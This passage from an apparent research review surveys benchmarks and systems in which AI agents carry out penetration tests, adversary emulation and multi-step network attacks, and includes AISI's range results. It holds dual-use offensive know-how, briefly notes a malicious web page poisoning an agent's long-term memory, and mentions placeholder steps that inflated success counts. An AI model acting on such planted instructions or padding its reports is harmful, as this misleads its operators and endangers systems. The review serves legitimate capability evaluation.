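Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between 24.5% and 47.0% of attempts that got into the first system failed to finish, which they call a "sustained-compromise gap". But Kimi-K3 was more likely to get from one system to the next (87%) than to get into the first one (73.8%). The other models show the same pattern. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, got into the first system 44.3% of the time and then completed each later step about 73% of the time on average. The later steps are therefore not obviously harder and may even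 be easier, but the attempts that got that far are also more likely to involve chains that suit the model. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to start some attempts with a foothold already in place to separate these explanations.

Information affected success much more than depth did. Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 55.7% to 20.1% when it wasn't given the services, CVEs and credentials, and to 15.4% when it wasn't given the map either. An outside tester usually starts with about as little information as in that last case and has to discover the rest, so 15.4% is more relevant to an unaided test. The 55.7% score may also reflect memory, because naming a public CVE can prompt a model to recall published attacks on it.

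The number of surrounding machines had a smaller effect. Each model did roughly ten percentage points worse with about 50 visible machines than with about seven. Kimi-K3's median attempt also grew from 104 tool calls to 177, and from 33 minutes to 57. In the largest networks, the median attempt lasted 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and almost 64 minutes, including some overhead, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attempts were limited to one hour, so many of these probably ran out of time, and a longer limit might have reduced the drop in performance.

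The ranking of the models is uncertain because the benchmark has only 287 independent chains and each model had one attempt per range and condition. The researchers therefore attach a cautious margin of eight percentage points to each overall score. By the same cautious standard, they cannot confirm a difference between any two adjacent models in the ranking, or any effect of network size. GPT-5.6-Luna also tended to stop early, and the benchmark counts refusals and early stops as failures, so its low score does not necessarily mean it lacked the skill.

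### What people supplied and what the ranges leave out

Nobody had to choose the systems for an individual range, deploy it or judge whether the attack succeeded, which is the main advance over expert-built ranges such as AISI's. People had earlier made the choices that applied to the whole collection. They selected the sources of vulnerable systems, the rules for including them, the reference architectures and the network sizes, and defined the list of abilities that RangeFactory tracks. They also supplied adapters, reusable software that sets the hidden objective for a given type of flaw and tests what the attacker has gained. A new type of flaw may need a new adapter. Jiang and colleagues did not record how many hours this work took, so the total saving in labour is unknown.

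Every range is a straight line of three systems, one in each layer, so an attacker never has to choose between promising routes or combine findings from two places. Every step exploits a known CVE, so the chains do not depend on the shared passwords and careless settings that matter in many real tests. All the machines are Linux containers, so the ranges include neither the Windows networks that many companies use to manage staff accounts nor the cloud services that control who can access what.

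Larger combinations of services may also be harder to automate. CVE-Factory's success rate was slightly higher for targets with two containers than for those with one, because most two-container targets were a standard web application and its database. For targets with three or four containers, the rate was about ten percentage points lower than for those with one.

The networks are also plausible inventions, so they do nothing to fill the gaps that AutoSUT found in threat data.

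Finally, the collection contains only chains that one agent could complete with notes on each step, so it probably lacks chains that need more skill or more than an hour. Models may therefore score higher on RangeBench than they would on a full range of workable chains. Testing chains with a stronger agent could allow the collection to include harder ones.

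## From threat report to attack plan: AURORA and a 2026 system that repairs its own failures

RangeFactory lets the attacking model reach its target any way it can. In adversary emulation, the attack should follow the methods of a particular group, so someone has to turn a published account of those methods into steps that work on the network under test.

Suppose Brackwell's directors read about a gang that steals from wholesalers and ask whether it could steal from them. The threat report describes a break-in at another company, where the gang logged in to a website with a stolen password, took over the web server, collected customer files and sent them out. The planner first has to extract these goals and methods and set aside details specific to that victim, such as its addresses and account names. Then it fits each goal to Brackwell's machines and software. It also has to order the steps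 so that each one has what it needs, such as finding the files before sending them out. An emulation platform such as Caldera then runs the steps. Some will fail, perhaps because a program is missing or an account lacks the right permissions, and someone has to repair them.

Specialists have mostly turned threat reports into attack plans by hand. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* outline how particular groups behave, for teams that test an organisation's defences or security products. MITRE chose to cover only a subset of the groups in ATT&CK, which it thought would test defences in distinctive ways.

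### AURORA: a language model and a planner

AURORA was the most advanced earlier attempt to automate this work. It uses a symbolic planner, a conventional program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. Like the early versions of Caldera, AURORA needs a formal statement of what each action requires and changes, but a language model writes many of these statements from the documentation of existing attack tools. The resulting library has 5,555 actions.

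The language model also reads the threat report and lists the ATT&CK techniques in it. The planner then gives a higher reward to actions that match the list. For a report on the Emotet malware campaign, the planner passed over a short route through a flaw in a web server and chose a longer one that began with a phishing email, as the real attackers did. It still adds actions that are not in the report if the plan needs them.

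A planner can guarantee that the steps fit together only if the statements are right. If the language model overlooks a requirement, the plan looks valid but fails when run. AURORA's choice of targets is also limited because it deploys ready-made virtual machines and cannot install a particular combination of software on them.

AURORA's scripts mark some steps as manual, so a person must, for example, make the attacker's program available to the victim and run it as a deceived employee would. According to AURORA's project page, the scripts run "semi-automatically" and users should follow the on-screen instructions. If a step fails, AURORA continues to the next step, even if it depends on the failed one.

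### A system that repairs failed steps

*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, published in July 2026 by Choi, Lee and colleagues at Chonnam National University in South Korea, describes a system meant to remove the remaining manual work. A language model reads the report in sections and lists the attackers' goals, leaving out details of the victim. It then uses the list and a written description of the test network to write commands, give each an ATT&CK label, and order them by their dependencies, without a symbolic planner. Conventional software converts the result into a Caldera plan and runs it.

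When a step fails, the system uses fixed rules to sort the error into one of four types. It then gives the model the failed command, the error, an explanation of that type of failure, the network description and a record of earlier repairs, and the model writes a new command. This can happen up to three times.

Choi and colleagues tested the system on 11 reports from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body that investigates intrusions. The reports average 41.5 pages and cover real incidents, including ransomware, spying on individuals and attacks through company websites. They ran each report five times with each of four models. GPT-4o is from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast are from 2025, so newer models may do better.

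With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the plans averaged 27.3 steps. On the first attempt, 69.63% of the steps ran successfully, and repairs raised this to 84.22%, leaving about four failed steps in an average plan. The other three models gained between 14 and 18 percentage points from repairs.

The table shows which of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures the system could repair.

| Type of failure | Failures | Recovered |
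|---|---|---|
| The command was badly formed | 245 | 101 (41%) |
| The step lacked permission or relied on something that had failed | 117 | 32 (27%) |
| A file, location or service did not exist | 31 | 19 (61%) |
| The step ran out of time | 26 | 4 (15%) |
| The system could not diagnose or repair the failure | 57 | 0 |
| Total | 476 | 156 (33%) |

These counts do not match the success rates, and the paper does not explain the difference. An increase from 69.63% to 84.22% across all the plans implies about 230 recovered steps. The system could therefore have repaired a third of the failures or nearly half.

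Repairs helped some reports much more than others. The gain was 33.8 percentage points for a report on targeted ransomware, where many of the failures came from one formatting mistake that the model could correct the same way each time. The gain was only 3.2 points for a report on an attack through a company's central management software. In another case, the step that set up control of a web server failed, and so did every step that relied on it. The researchers did not test a simpler version that returns the error to the model without sorting it, so it is unclear how much the sorting contributes.

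### How much of the report reaches the plan

A plan can run well and still leave out much of what the attackers did, so Choi and colleagues compared the techniques in each plan with those in the report. They measured precision, the share of the plan's techniques that also appear in the report, and recall, the share of the report's techniques that also appear in the plan.

In a worked example for a report on targeted phishing, the plan and the report had 19 techniques in common, two appeared only in the plan, and 35 appeared only in the report. Precision was 19 out of 21, or about 90%, because nearly all the plan's techniques were in the report. Recall was only 19 out of 54, or about 35%, because the plan left out most of the report's techniques.

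Across all 11 reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 73.95% precision and 52.48% recall, so the plans missed about half of the reported techniques. Step success is a poor guide to recall. For the phishing report, 96% of steps ran after repairs, the highest share for any report, but recall averaged only 42% over the five runs.

A model can improve its step success by attempting fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest step success of the four models, at 87.86%, but its plans averaged only 13.3 steps. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low when either is low, was the lowest of the four at 42.58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.50%.

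The recall scores may be somewhat too low, because some techniques counted as missing were carried out as part of another step. For example, one plan created and started a Windows service in a single step, which counted as one technique, while the report listed two. Choi and colleagues do not say how many omissions have this explanation, and other omissions in the same plan were real gaps.

Both measures also depend on labels that the model attached to its own commands. A command with the right label counts as a match even if it does something different from what the attackers did. About 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's steps had labels that do not exist in the version of ATT&CK used for the test. Neither measure depends on the order of the steps, so a plan with the right techniques in the wrong order would get a perfect score.

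### The comparison with AURORA

Choi and colleagues also ran their system on ten reports from AURORA's collection and compared its plans with those AURORA's developers had published. Both sets ran in the Windows environment AURORA provides.

| Average over ten reports | AURORA | Chonnam system |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a plan | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Step success before repair | 60.72% | 32.90% |
| Step success after repair | no repair | 65.17% |
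| Precision | 28.25% | 27.31% |
| Recall | 23.85% | 34.71% |

The evidence that the Chonnam system has higher step success is thin, although the paper presents the result as an improvement on the state of the art. The system did better on five reports, worse on four and the same on one. The two systems also used different language models, and only one could retry.

AURORA draws on commands already known to work, while the Chonnam system writes each command from scratch. Only a third of the Chonnam system's commands worked at first, but repairs roughly doubled that share. At least on these reports, a model that revises its commands after errors can therefore reach about the same step success as a large library of prepared actions.

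The Chonnam system also did far worse here than on the Korean reports, where its first attempts succeeded about 70% of the time and its precision was almost three times as high. Choi and colleagues attribute the lower initial success to the shorter length of AURORA's reports, which average 5,561 words. The Korean reports average 30,840 and often include file locations and the attackers' commands. If they are right, the better results depend on investigators having already written down much of what the model needs. A user with an ordinary threat report can expect results closer to those in the table.

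### What "fully automated" covers

The title is accurate in that nobody had to write, run or repair a step once the system had its input files, but people had done a good deal of work before that.

An operator described the network in writing, including its addresses, operating systems, installed software and user accounts. For one report, the description also included a working website login, a list of attack tools ready for download and the location of the files to steal. A real attacker would have to find or prepare all of these. The description therefore contains much of what AutoSUT found missing from threat data.

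The researchers also prepared the machines for each report, for example by installing a web server or setting up shared folders. Five of the 11 attacks used only one target machine, and only two used all three. Caldera carries out its steps through a client program on the first target machine, so the tests assume some control of that machine from the start. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an operator has to prepare the environment and its description, and they suggest automating both in future.

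They also switched off endpoint protection, the software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, so that the results would depend only on the quality of the plans. This is reasonable for testing whether commands work, but the success rates do not apply to protected machines. To show that the network was still secure, the researchers checked it against a government list of security settings, and it passed 91% of the checks. The failed checks included firewalls, antivirus software and the latest security updates, which matter far more to an attacker than most items on the list. The network also had no active defender.

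According to the paper, the plans for all 11 reports reached the attackers' final goal. The goal was to send out stolen data in ten reports and to encrypt files in three (two reports had both). A plan counted as reaching its goal if it contained a step with the right ATT&CK label and that step ran. This is a weaker test than a penetration tester would apply for end-to-end success, because the step did not have to depend on the earlier ones. The average plan reached its goal despite about four failed steps, so at least some of the steps were probably unnecessary for reaching it.

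Some steps counted as successful may have done nothing, because the model's instructions allowed it to insert a placeholder, such as a command that only prints a message, when a real command was impossible. One of the paper's sample repairs also replaces a failed attempt to collect information with substitute output. The paper does not report how many steps were placeholders, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the 84.22%.

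### When a working step does not resemble the attack

Repairing a step can make it less faithful to the reported attack. Some of the Chonnam system's repairs replaced an unavailable program with one built into Windows, or moved files to a folder where the account had permission to write. The new step may achieve the same purpose and keep the same ATT&CK label, but a defender looking for the original program or folder would see something different. If the test is meant to find out whether Brackwell would notice this particular gang, such a repair could change the result.

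The emulation platform also leaves its own traces. *AttackMate* (2026), a paper on another emulation tool, explains that existing tools usually depend on client programs installed on the target machines. These programs leave suspicious traces that make the emulation easy to tell apart from a human attacker. A defender could therefore detect the emulation from traces that the real group would not leave.

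In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) measured the techniques agents used during attacks rather than those listed in a plan. They instructed agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five well-known groups linked to governments. A language model identified the techniques from the logs of each attack, and a person checked its work. In the network where the agents got furthest, 55% to 80% of the observed techniques appeared in ATT&CK's profile of the assigned group.

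All five versions of the agent began their attacks in the same way, whichever group they were supposed to imitate, and differed only later. None of them got in through phishing, wrote custom malware, encrypted its communications with the machines it controlled or removed its traces, although several of these groups are known for doing so. Many techniques are common to several groups, so an agent could match a large part of a group's profile without being told to imitate it. A better test would compare each attack with the other four profiles and with the attack of an agent that had no group to imitate.

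Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals could now pass for government hackers, which would make it harder to identify attackers by their techniques. The overlap lends this concern some support, but the study did not ask analysts to identify the attackers, so it does not show that the agents would have fooled anyone.

### Thirty-five cents and five months

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Chonnam system took 3.3 minutes on average to write and repair a plan, and cost $0.35 in model fees. A complete run, including execution, took about 23 minutes. Choi and colleagues compare this with the 14 attack scenarios that specialists built by hand for MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations between 2019 and 2025, a rate of about one every five months.

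Five months is the average gap between publications. It doesn't measure how many hours each scenario took, and MITRE may have had reasons other than labour for publishing only 14. The $0.35 also leaves out the time people spent preparing the machines and describing the network.

At least some of MITRE's scenarios come with instructions for building the target network, and other researchers can reuse them, as the developers of Bounty Hunter did. The Chonnam plans are written for an existing network and lack about half of the reported techniques, so they are better seen as quick first drafts. A specialist who could correct a draft in a day would still save a great deal of time, but the study did not measure how long corrections take.

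### Planning without a language model

*Bounty Hunter*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE and RWTH Aachen University, describes a planner for Caldera that uses no language model. A user chooses a goal from Caldera's library of actions, and the planner works out how to reach it. The planner can link actions because most of them are already labeled with the information they need and produce.

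The planner chooses between actions by estimating how much each one contributes to the goal. By default, the goal is worth 1,000 points, and every other action is worth 1 point plus 0.4 times the value of whatever follows it. Suppose the goal is to send out a sensitive folder, which requires finding the folder and then compressing it. Compressing the folder is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401 points, and finding it is worth 1 + 0.4 × 401, or about 161. The planner runs the most valuable action whose requirements it has already met. Each result gives it more information, so it can plan as it goes.

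This also lets Bounty Hunter respond to a failure by looking for another action that produces the same information, whereas the Chonnam system rewrites the failed command. In its main experiment, Bounty Hunter had to take over a small Windows network of two workstations and a central server, knowing only a range of addresses to scan. A search for stored passwords found nothing, so the planner chose another way to get one and reached the goal. The whole attack took about 12.5 minutes.

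A second experiment showed that a user can make the planner prefer actions that are harder or easier to detect, which helps match an exercise to the trainees' skill. In a third, the researchers let chance influence the choice of actions and generated 1,000 attack sequences, 999 of them different. The sequences averaged 15.6 actions, many of them unrelated to the goal. Making the goal worth ten times as much reduced the average to 5.2 actions and the number of different sequences to 628.

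People supplied the knowledge behind these plans. Anyone who adds an action has to define its requirements and results, and the first break-in follows short sequences users prepare in advance. For the main experiment, the researchers added 22 actions based on one of MITRE's hand-built scenarios, including those needed to reach the goal. They also had to turn off antivirus software, which would have blocked Caldera's standard client programs.

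Bounty Hunter does not read threat reports, so any resemblance to a real group depends on the actions and restrictions a person gives it. MITRE's scenario, for instance, re-enacts a campaign by APT29, a Russian espionage group, that began with phishing. The researchers replaced the phishing with password guessing to test whether the planner could break in by itself. The planner succeeded, but the attack no longer began the way APT29's did.

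## PentestEval and CheckMate: why success at single stages does not add up to a whole test

In an ordinary penetration test, the testers learn about the network as they go and must work out how to use each discovery, without a reported attack to re-enact. At Brackwell, for instance, they had to realise that a backup program's login might give them access to a machine in the accounts department. Language models have often managed the separate steps of a test without completing the whole test.

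PentestGPT, published in 2024, was an early example. It split the work among three sessions of a language model. One kept the plan as a tree of tasks, another turned the next task into commands, and the third condensed the output for the planning session. A person ran the commands. According to He and colleagues, PentestGPT completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 (March 2023) did alone. But it failed most often because it lost track of what had happened earlier in the session, which the task tree was meant to prevent. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) took that failure as the starting point for an experiment on memory.

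### Scoring the stages separately

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, divided a penetration test into six stages to find out where models fail. They built 12 practice targets based on real incidents, mostly web applications, and had experts attack each one by hand to establish the right answers. They did not score the first stage, collecting information about the target, because ordinary scanning tools handle it. Nine language models did the other five, the oldest being GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2023, and the newest GPT-OSS-120b, from August 2025.

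| Stage | What the score measures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gather possible weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Discard those that do not apply | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 |
| Choose what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 |
| Write the attack | Share of attacks that had the intended effect | 0.26 |
| Repair an attack that will not run | Share that ran after up to five tries | 0.60 |

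A perfect score is 1. At each stage the models received the experts' answers to the previous one, so the scores show how well they did when everything before that stage had gone perfectly. The repair score is also generous, because a repaired attack counted as a success if it ran without errors, even if it achieved nothing.

The models found only 17% of the weaknesses that have no CVE. They also missed some well-documented ones. One target ran a reporting program called JimuReport on top of the popular web framework Spring Boot. Most models researched Spring Boot and missed the published flaws in JimuReport. About half of the errors in discarding weaknesses involved version numbers. Some models wrongly placed version 5.0.20 outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written in mathematical symbols, but not when it was written in words.

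Choosing what to attack next requires understanding the order in which weaknesses can be exploited. On one target, an attacker has to log in as an administrator before a more serious flaw becomes usable. GPT-4o (May 2024) rated each weakness in isolation and missed the connection. On average, the models agreed with the experts about as well as a simple ranking by standard severity scores did (0.245). Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average to 0.31, while telling them what the next step should achieve raised it to 0.50. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in deciding what the next step should achieve.

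When the models wrote attacks, they often left out required settings. They also "corrected" unusual characters that looked like mistakes but were essential to the attack.

### From stages to whole attacks

Yang and colleagues built a simple pipeline that passes the output of each stage to the next, and it reached the final objective in 31% of runs. Multiplying the first four stage scores gives only about 1%. That product is a poor estimate of the success rate because most of the stage scores measure agreement with experts rather than probability, and an attacker needs only one weakness that works, not the experts' complete list. The only way to learn how often a system completes an attack is to run the whole attack.

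Yang and colleagues did this with several systems, all running on GPT-4o. They also gave their pipeline the experts' answers for some stages.

| System | Runs that reached the final objective |
|---|---|
| PentestGPT, operated by experts | 39% |
| PentestGPT, with an agent in place of the experts | 31% |
| Simple pipeline | 31% |
| Nuclei, a scanner with no language model | 11% |
| VulnBot, a team of agents | 6% |
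| PentestAgent, a team of agents | 3% |
| Pipeline with the experts' list of weaknesses | 50% |
| The same, with inapplicable weaknesses removed by experts | 53% |
| The same, with experts also choosing each attack | 67% |

Each system had three runs on each target, 36 in all, so one run accounts for almost three percentage points. The advantage of having experts operate PentestGPT is three runs.

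Yang and colleagues describe the choice of attack as a major bottleneck. Correcting it added 14 percentage points, but the experts' list of weaknesses added 19. Even when experts had made every earlier choice, the pipeline failed in a third of runs because GPT-4o could not write a working attack. The exact rates for the last three rows are uncertain, but the paper's counts of targets that each version solved in some or all runs imply success rates of at least 56%, 58% and 72%.

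A whole test also requires going back to earlier stages when new information turns up. On one target, the first successful attack revealed source code that mentioned a hidden page, and that page was the way in. Every system received the same code, and the pipeline added the page to its list of weaknesses. But PentestGPT returned to the page only after trying other things, and PentestAgent never noticed it. A test of separate stages would miss this kind of failure, because the models would start the next stage with a finished list of weaknesses.

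### A general coding agent and an outside planner

PentestEval's end-to-end results come from one 2024 model. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), also published in December 2025, included newer models in its comparison. It tested Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Claude Code was not built specifically for penetration testing, but it did much better than the specialised systems.

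The targets were 120 randomly chosen packages from Vulhub, disguised so that the agents would not recognise them. The researchers judged by hand how far each system got through a series of milestones, from listing the services on a machine to controlling it. PentestAgent found or wrote attacks but did not carry them out successfully. Claude Code often gained interactive access to the machine. Two other general coding agents, Codex with o4-mini (April 2025) and Gemini Code Assist with Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), did not get past basic scanning.

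Claude Code was still disorganised. It would download a promising attack, then abandon it to write a different one. It skipped investigative steps and missed clues, such as a pattern in web addresses from which an experienced tester would recognise the site's software. It also tended to write its own scripts when established tools would have done the job better.

Wang and colleagues therefore built CheckMate, which takes the planning away from the agent. Like AURORA, it uses a conventional planning program, but it does not need to know in advance what each action will reveal. The planner records what is known about the target and works out which actions are possible. A language model chooses one of them, an agent carries it out, and the results update the record. The agent handles only one small task at a time and does not have to remember the whole test.

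CheckMate raised the success rate by over 20% compared with Claude Code, and 88% of its attempts gained interactive access. On 20 targets that both systems could break into, CheckMate cost $0.68 on average, 53% less than Claude Code, and took 7.75 minutes, 54% less. On tasks repeated three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of them. In one case, Claude Code took 26 steps to break into an old messaging server and CheckMate took three.

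Besides the planner, CheckMate added a large catalogue of prepared actions for specialist tools, including ready-made attacks on known flaws. To separate these effects, the researchers tested one version of Claude Code with searchable information about the same tools and another that kept a structured plan. On 20 targets, these two versions, the original Claude Code and CheckMate all broke in at least once, and CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest. This is good evidence that the planner saves time and money on targets an agent can already handle, but it does not show how much of the 20% gain came from the planner and how much from the catalogue.

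The test also covered only part of an attack, because most Vulhub packages contain a single vulnerable program and offer few chances to move to another machine or gain higher privileges. CheckMate's 88% is its success rate at breaking into one machine, not at completing a test like Brackwell's.

### What agents lose between stages

On larger networks, an agent has to keep track of which password belongs to which account, which machines it controls and how it can reach the others. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that agents often make mistakes with this information (summarised in Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*).

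Agents rely on outdated information, or record information under the wrong machine, account or route. They accept plausible output as proof that an action worked. They have trouble recovering from failures, and pass mistakes on to other agents. At Brackwell, an agent might record the backup login under the wrong server, see an ordinary welcome page when it tries the login there, and report that it has reached accounts. Every later step would then start from a machine the agent does not control.

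The reviewers attribute most failures in moving between machines to an outdated picture of the network. RangeBench also shows success falling along the chain of stages, but its results do not isolate the cause.

Incalmo, a research system for attacks across several machines, reached the target assets in 37 of 40 environments, while the best system it was compared with reached them in three. A language model plans the attack and specialist agents carry out the steps. The large gap suggests that this division of work matters, but a comparison of whole systems cannot show which part of the design was responsible.

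The reviewers also made recommendations for running tests safely. Before an agent tries a password it has found, they want it to record:

- where the password came from and who owns it
- which targets the agent may try it on
- when it expires
- how the agent has permission to check it

With such a record, an agent at Brackwell could try the backup login on the accounts machine but would have reason to leave the warehouse controls alone, because they are out of scope.

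The review says that something other than the model that carries out an action should check whether it succeeded. It also says that testing systems should restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy that an agent changes, and that researchers should measure how well they do so. Evaluations should track the risk of locked accounts and interrupted services, as well as what the defenders' monitoring tools detected. Few of the experiments described so far measured any of these, although a customer would care about all of them.

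There is least evidence on persistence, which means keeping access to a system over time. Only five of the 111 studies covered it. One of them found that a malicious web page could plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, which then affected its later sessions on other sites.

### Does the limit lie in the model or the harness?

An agent that loses track of a test might need a better model or a better harness. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few comparisons that can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The researchers ran five existing systems with each of four models and counted the best of three attempts for each combination. The table shows two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (August 2025).

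| System | Web tasks solved, GPT-4o | Web tasks solved, GPT-5 | Practice machines (of 13), GPT-4o | Practice machines (of 13), GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 5 | 7 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 4 | 7 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 6 | 7 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 | 8 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 4 | 4 |

On the web tasks, every system did better with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and the worst system with GPT-5 did slightly better than the best with GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues argue that many harness features only make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. For example, summaries of earlier output matter less when a model can read much more text at once.

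They also say, on weaker evidence, that better models shrank the gap between systems by more than half. On the web tasks, the gap between the best and worst systems fell only from 12 percentage points to nine. They get the larger reduction by dividing each gap by the lowest score. On the practice machines, they say the gap shrank from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, a system designed for Windows networks. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four.

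A harness that works well on one set of tasks may also do badly on another. With GPT-4o, PentestAgent beat PentestGPT on these web tasks, but in PentestEval, PentestAgent succeeded in 3% of runs and automated PentestGPT in 31%. Peng (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of LLM-Based Automated Penetration Testing*, criticises the field for lacking large-scale comparisons on a common benchmark, and this reversal shows why they are needed.

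Deng and colleagues also examined 200 failed attempts. They attributed 42% to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning or lost information. Missing tools and knowledge caused most failures on short web tasks. On a network of five Windows machines, where attacks need five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted after the tools improved. The researchers think the underlying problem is that agents cannot judge how hard a task is, so they spend too long on unpromising routes or give up on good ones.

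The paper's own system, PentestGPT v2, estimates the difficulty of each route and uses the estimate to decide which to pursue. With Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), it solved up to 91% of the web tasks, compared with 61% for the best earlier system. It took over four of the five Windows machines, while earlier systems managed at most two. In a separate test, adding difficulty estimates reduced planning failures from 58% to 27%. These results support the view that a harness can still make a large difference, at least with models from 2025. They don't show whether newer models can judge difficulty without help.

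The comparison between Claude Code and the earlier systems is less useful here because it changed the model and the harness together. Wang and colleagues then replaced one part at a time. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in OpenInterpreter, a different agent, and they ran o4-mini in Claude Code. Neither combination confirmed an exploitable vulnerability on any target. Claude Code's success therefore seems to depend on both the model and the harness, but the test used only one replacement for each, and o4-mini is a small model.

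Lovelace and colleagues compared two generations of PentestGPT. The older version ran on Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), with a person typing its commands, and the newer one ran on its own with Claude Opus 4.8 (2026). The newer version broke into all three practice machines, while the older one broke into only one and completed about half of the subtasks on the other two. The model, the harness, the degree of autonomy and the memory system all changed at once, so the researchers do not try to identify which change caused the improvement. All three machines also have published solutions, which may have been in the models' training data.

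The memory experiment is more informative. The researchers tested each version with and without a record of what it had already explored. The record did not improve either version's results, and it nearly tripled the older version's thinking time per step. The newer version already retained the information without the record. In the older version's failed runs that the researchers could review, the agent usually had the evidence it needed but never turned it into an idea for an attack.

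This seems to conflict with the review of 111 studies, which attributes failures to outdated and misfiled knowledge, but the two may describe different tests. Lovelace and colleagues used single machines, where an agent has few accounts and routes to track. The review drew its conclusion about outdated knowledge from attacks that move across a network, where better memory could still help.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, argue for storing knowledge outside the model. Their system, Intentest, keeps verified facts in a permanent record and requires each new line of attack to start from those facts. They criticise CheckMate's planner for depending on predefined facts and actions, which they say could leave it stuck on an unfamiliar flaw. Intentest's success rate on capture-the-flag tasks was about 44 percentage points higher than VulnBot's, though this again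 compares two entire systems. When they switched off only the part of Intentest that suggests what to try next, the system could still solve the same tasks. With that part on, it used about 33% fewer rounds on successful medium tasks and 48% fewer on hard ones.

CheckMate's smaller comparison had a similar result: all four versions could break in, but their costs differed. The clearest benefit of structured planning in these two studies is efficiency, which can still affect success because nearly all tests have a budget or a deadline.

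### Why average scores fell while models improved

He and colleagues averaged the best reported results on penetration-testing benchmarks for each year. The average was 30% in 2023, 25% in 2024 and below 15% in 2025 and 2026. It fell even though models improved considerably, because each year's average comes from different benchmarks and the newer ones are harder. The 2023 average covers one benchmark and the 2024 average covers five.

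Early benchmarks were mostly capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent knows which machine to attack and that it has a flaw. Later ones more often used real software, several machines or active protection. CyberGym-E2E, for example, requires an agent to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. Agents completed the whole sequence in 7.6% of cases, but succeeded in 82.3% when they only had to repair the flaw. In PACEbench, every agent scored zero on the tasks where a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests, protected the target.

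Some of the older scores were probably also too high. Researchers compared agents' results on published capture-the-flag tasks with their results in live competitions, and found 71 cases where an agent had recalled the answer from its training data. Excluding these cases lowered the average success rate by 29%.

Newer systems usually do better than older ones on the same benchmark, as they did on Deng and colleagues' web tasks. Scores on a new benchmark can also be high. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reported that the best of 19 models scored 69.3% in a trial against 300 servers, although the models had no prior knowledge of the targets.

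Most of these studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. PentestEval's 31% figure, which the San Bernardino review still cited in late 2026, came from a model released in May 2024. AISI has since seen much newer models take over entire practice networks without help.

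## The UK AI Security Institute's test networks, from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI first measured models' hacking ability with adapted capture-the-flag tasks. It then began designing its own ranges because of the shortcomings Ghanem described. A range tests whether a model can link the stages of an attack, which the systems in PentestEval often failed to do.

In a testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the security company's expertise in designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

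### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network) and a 32-step attack chain. The attacker starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. It also counts the steps each model completes, so a failed attempt still shows how far the model got.

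A model must be very reliable to complete all 32 steps. If it had one try at each step and the same chance of success every time, it would need a 96.3% chance per step to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can try again, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability per step can double the rate of end-to-end success.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. In the same AISI evaluation, it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. AISI initially counted two successes in ten attempts, but Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* later reported three.

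A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in its development, then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment. Brackwell's warehouse controls were off limits to its testers, but an attack on a range can't disrupt real deliveries.

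Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. Even if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes would split at least as unevenly as three and six more than a third of the time by chance. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no earlier model had done it. By July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

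### How compute budgets change the score

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens and count it as a failure if the model has not finished. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones.

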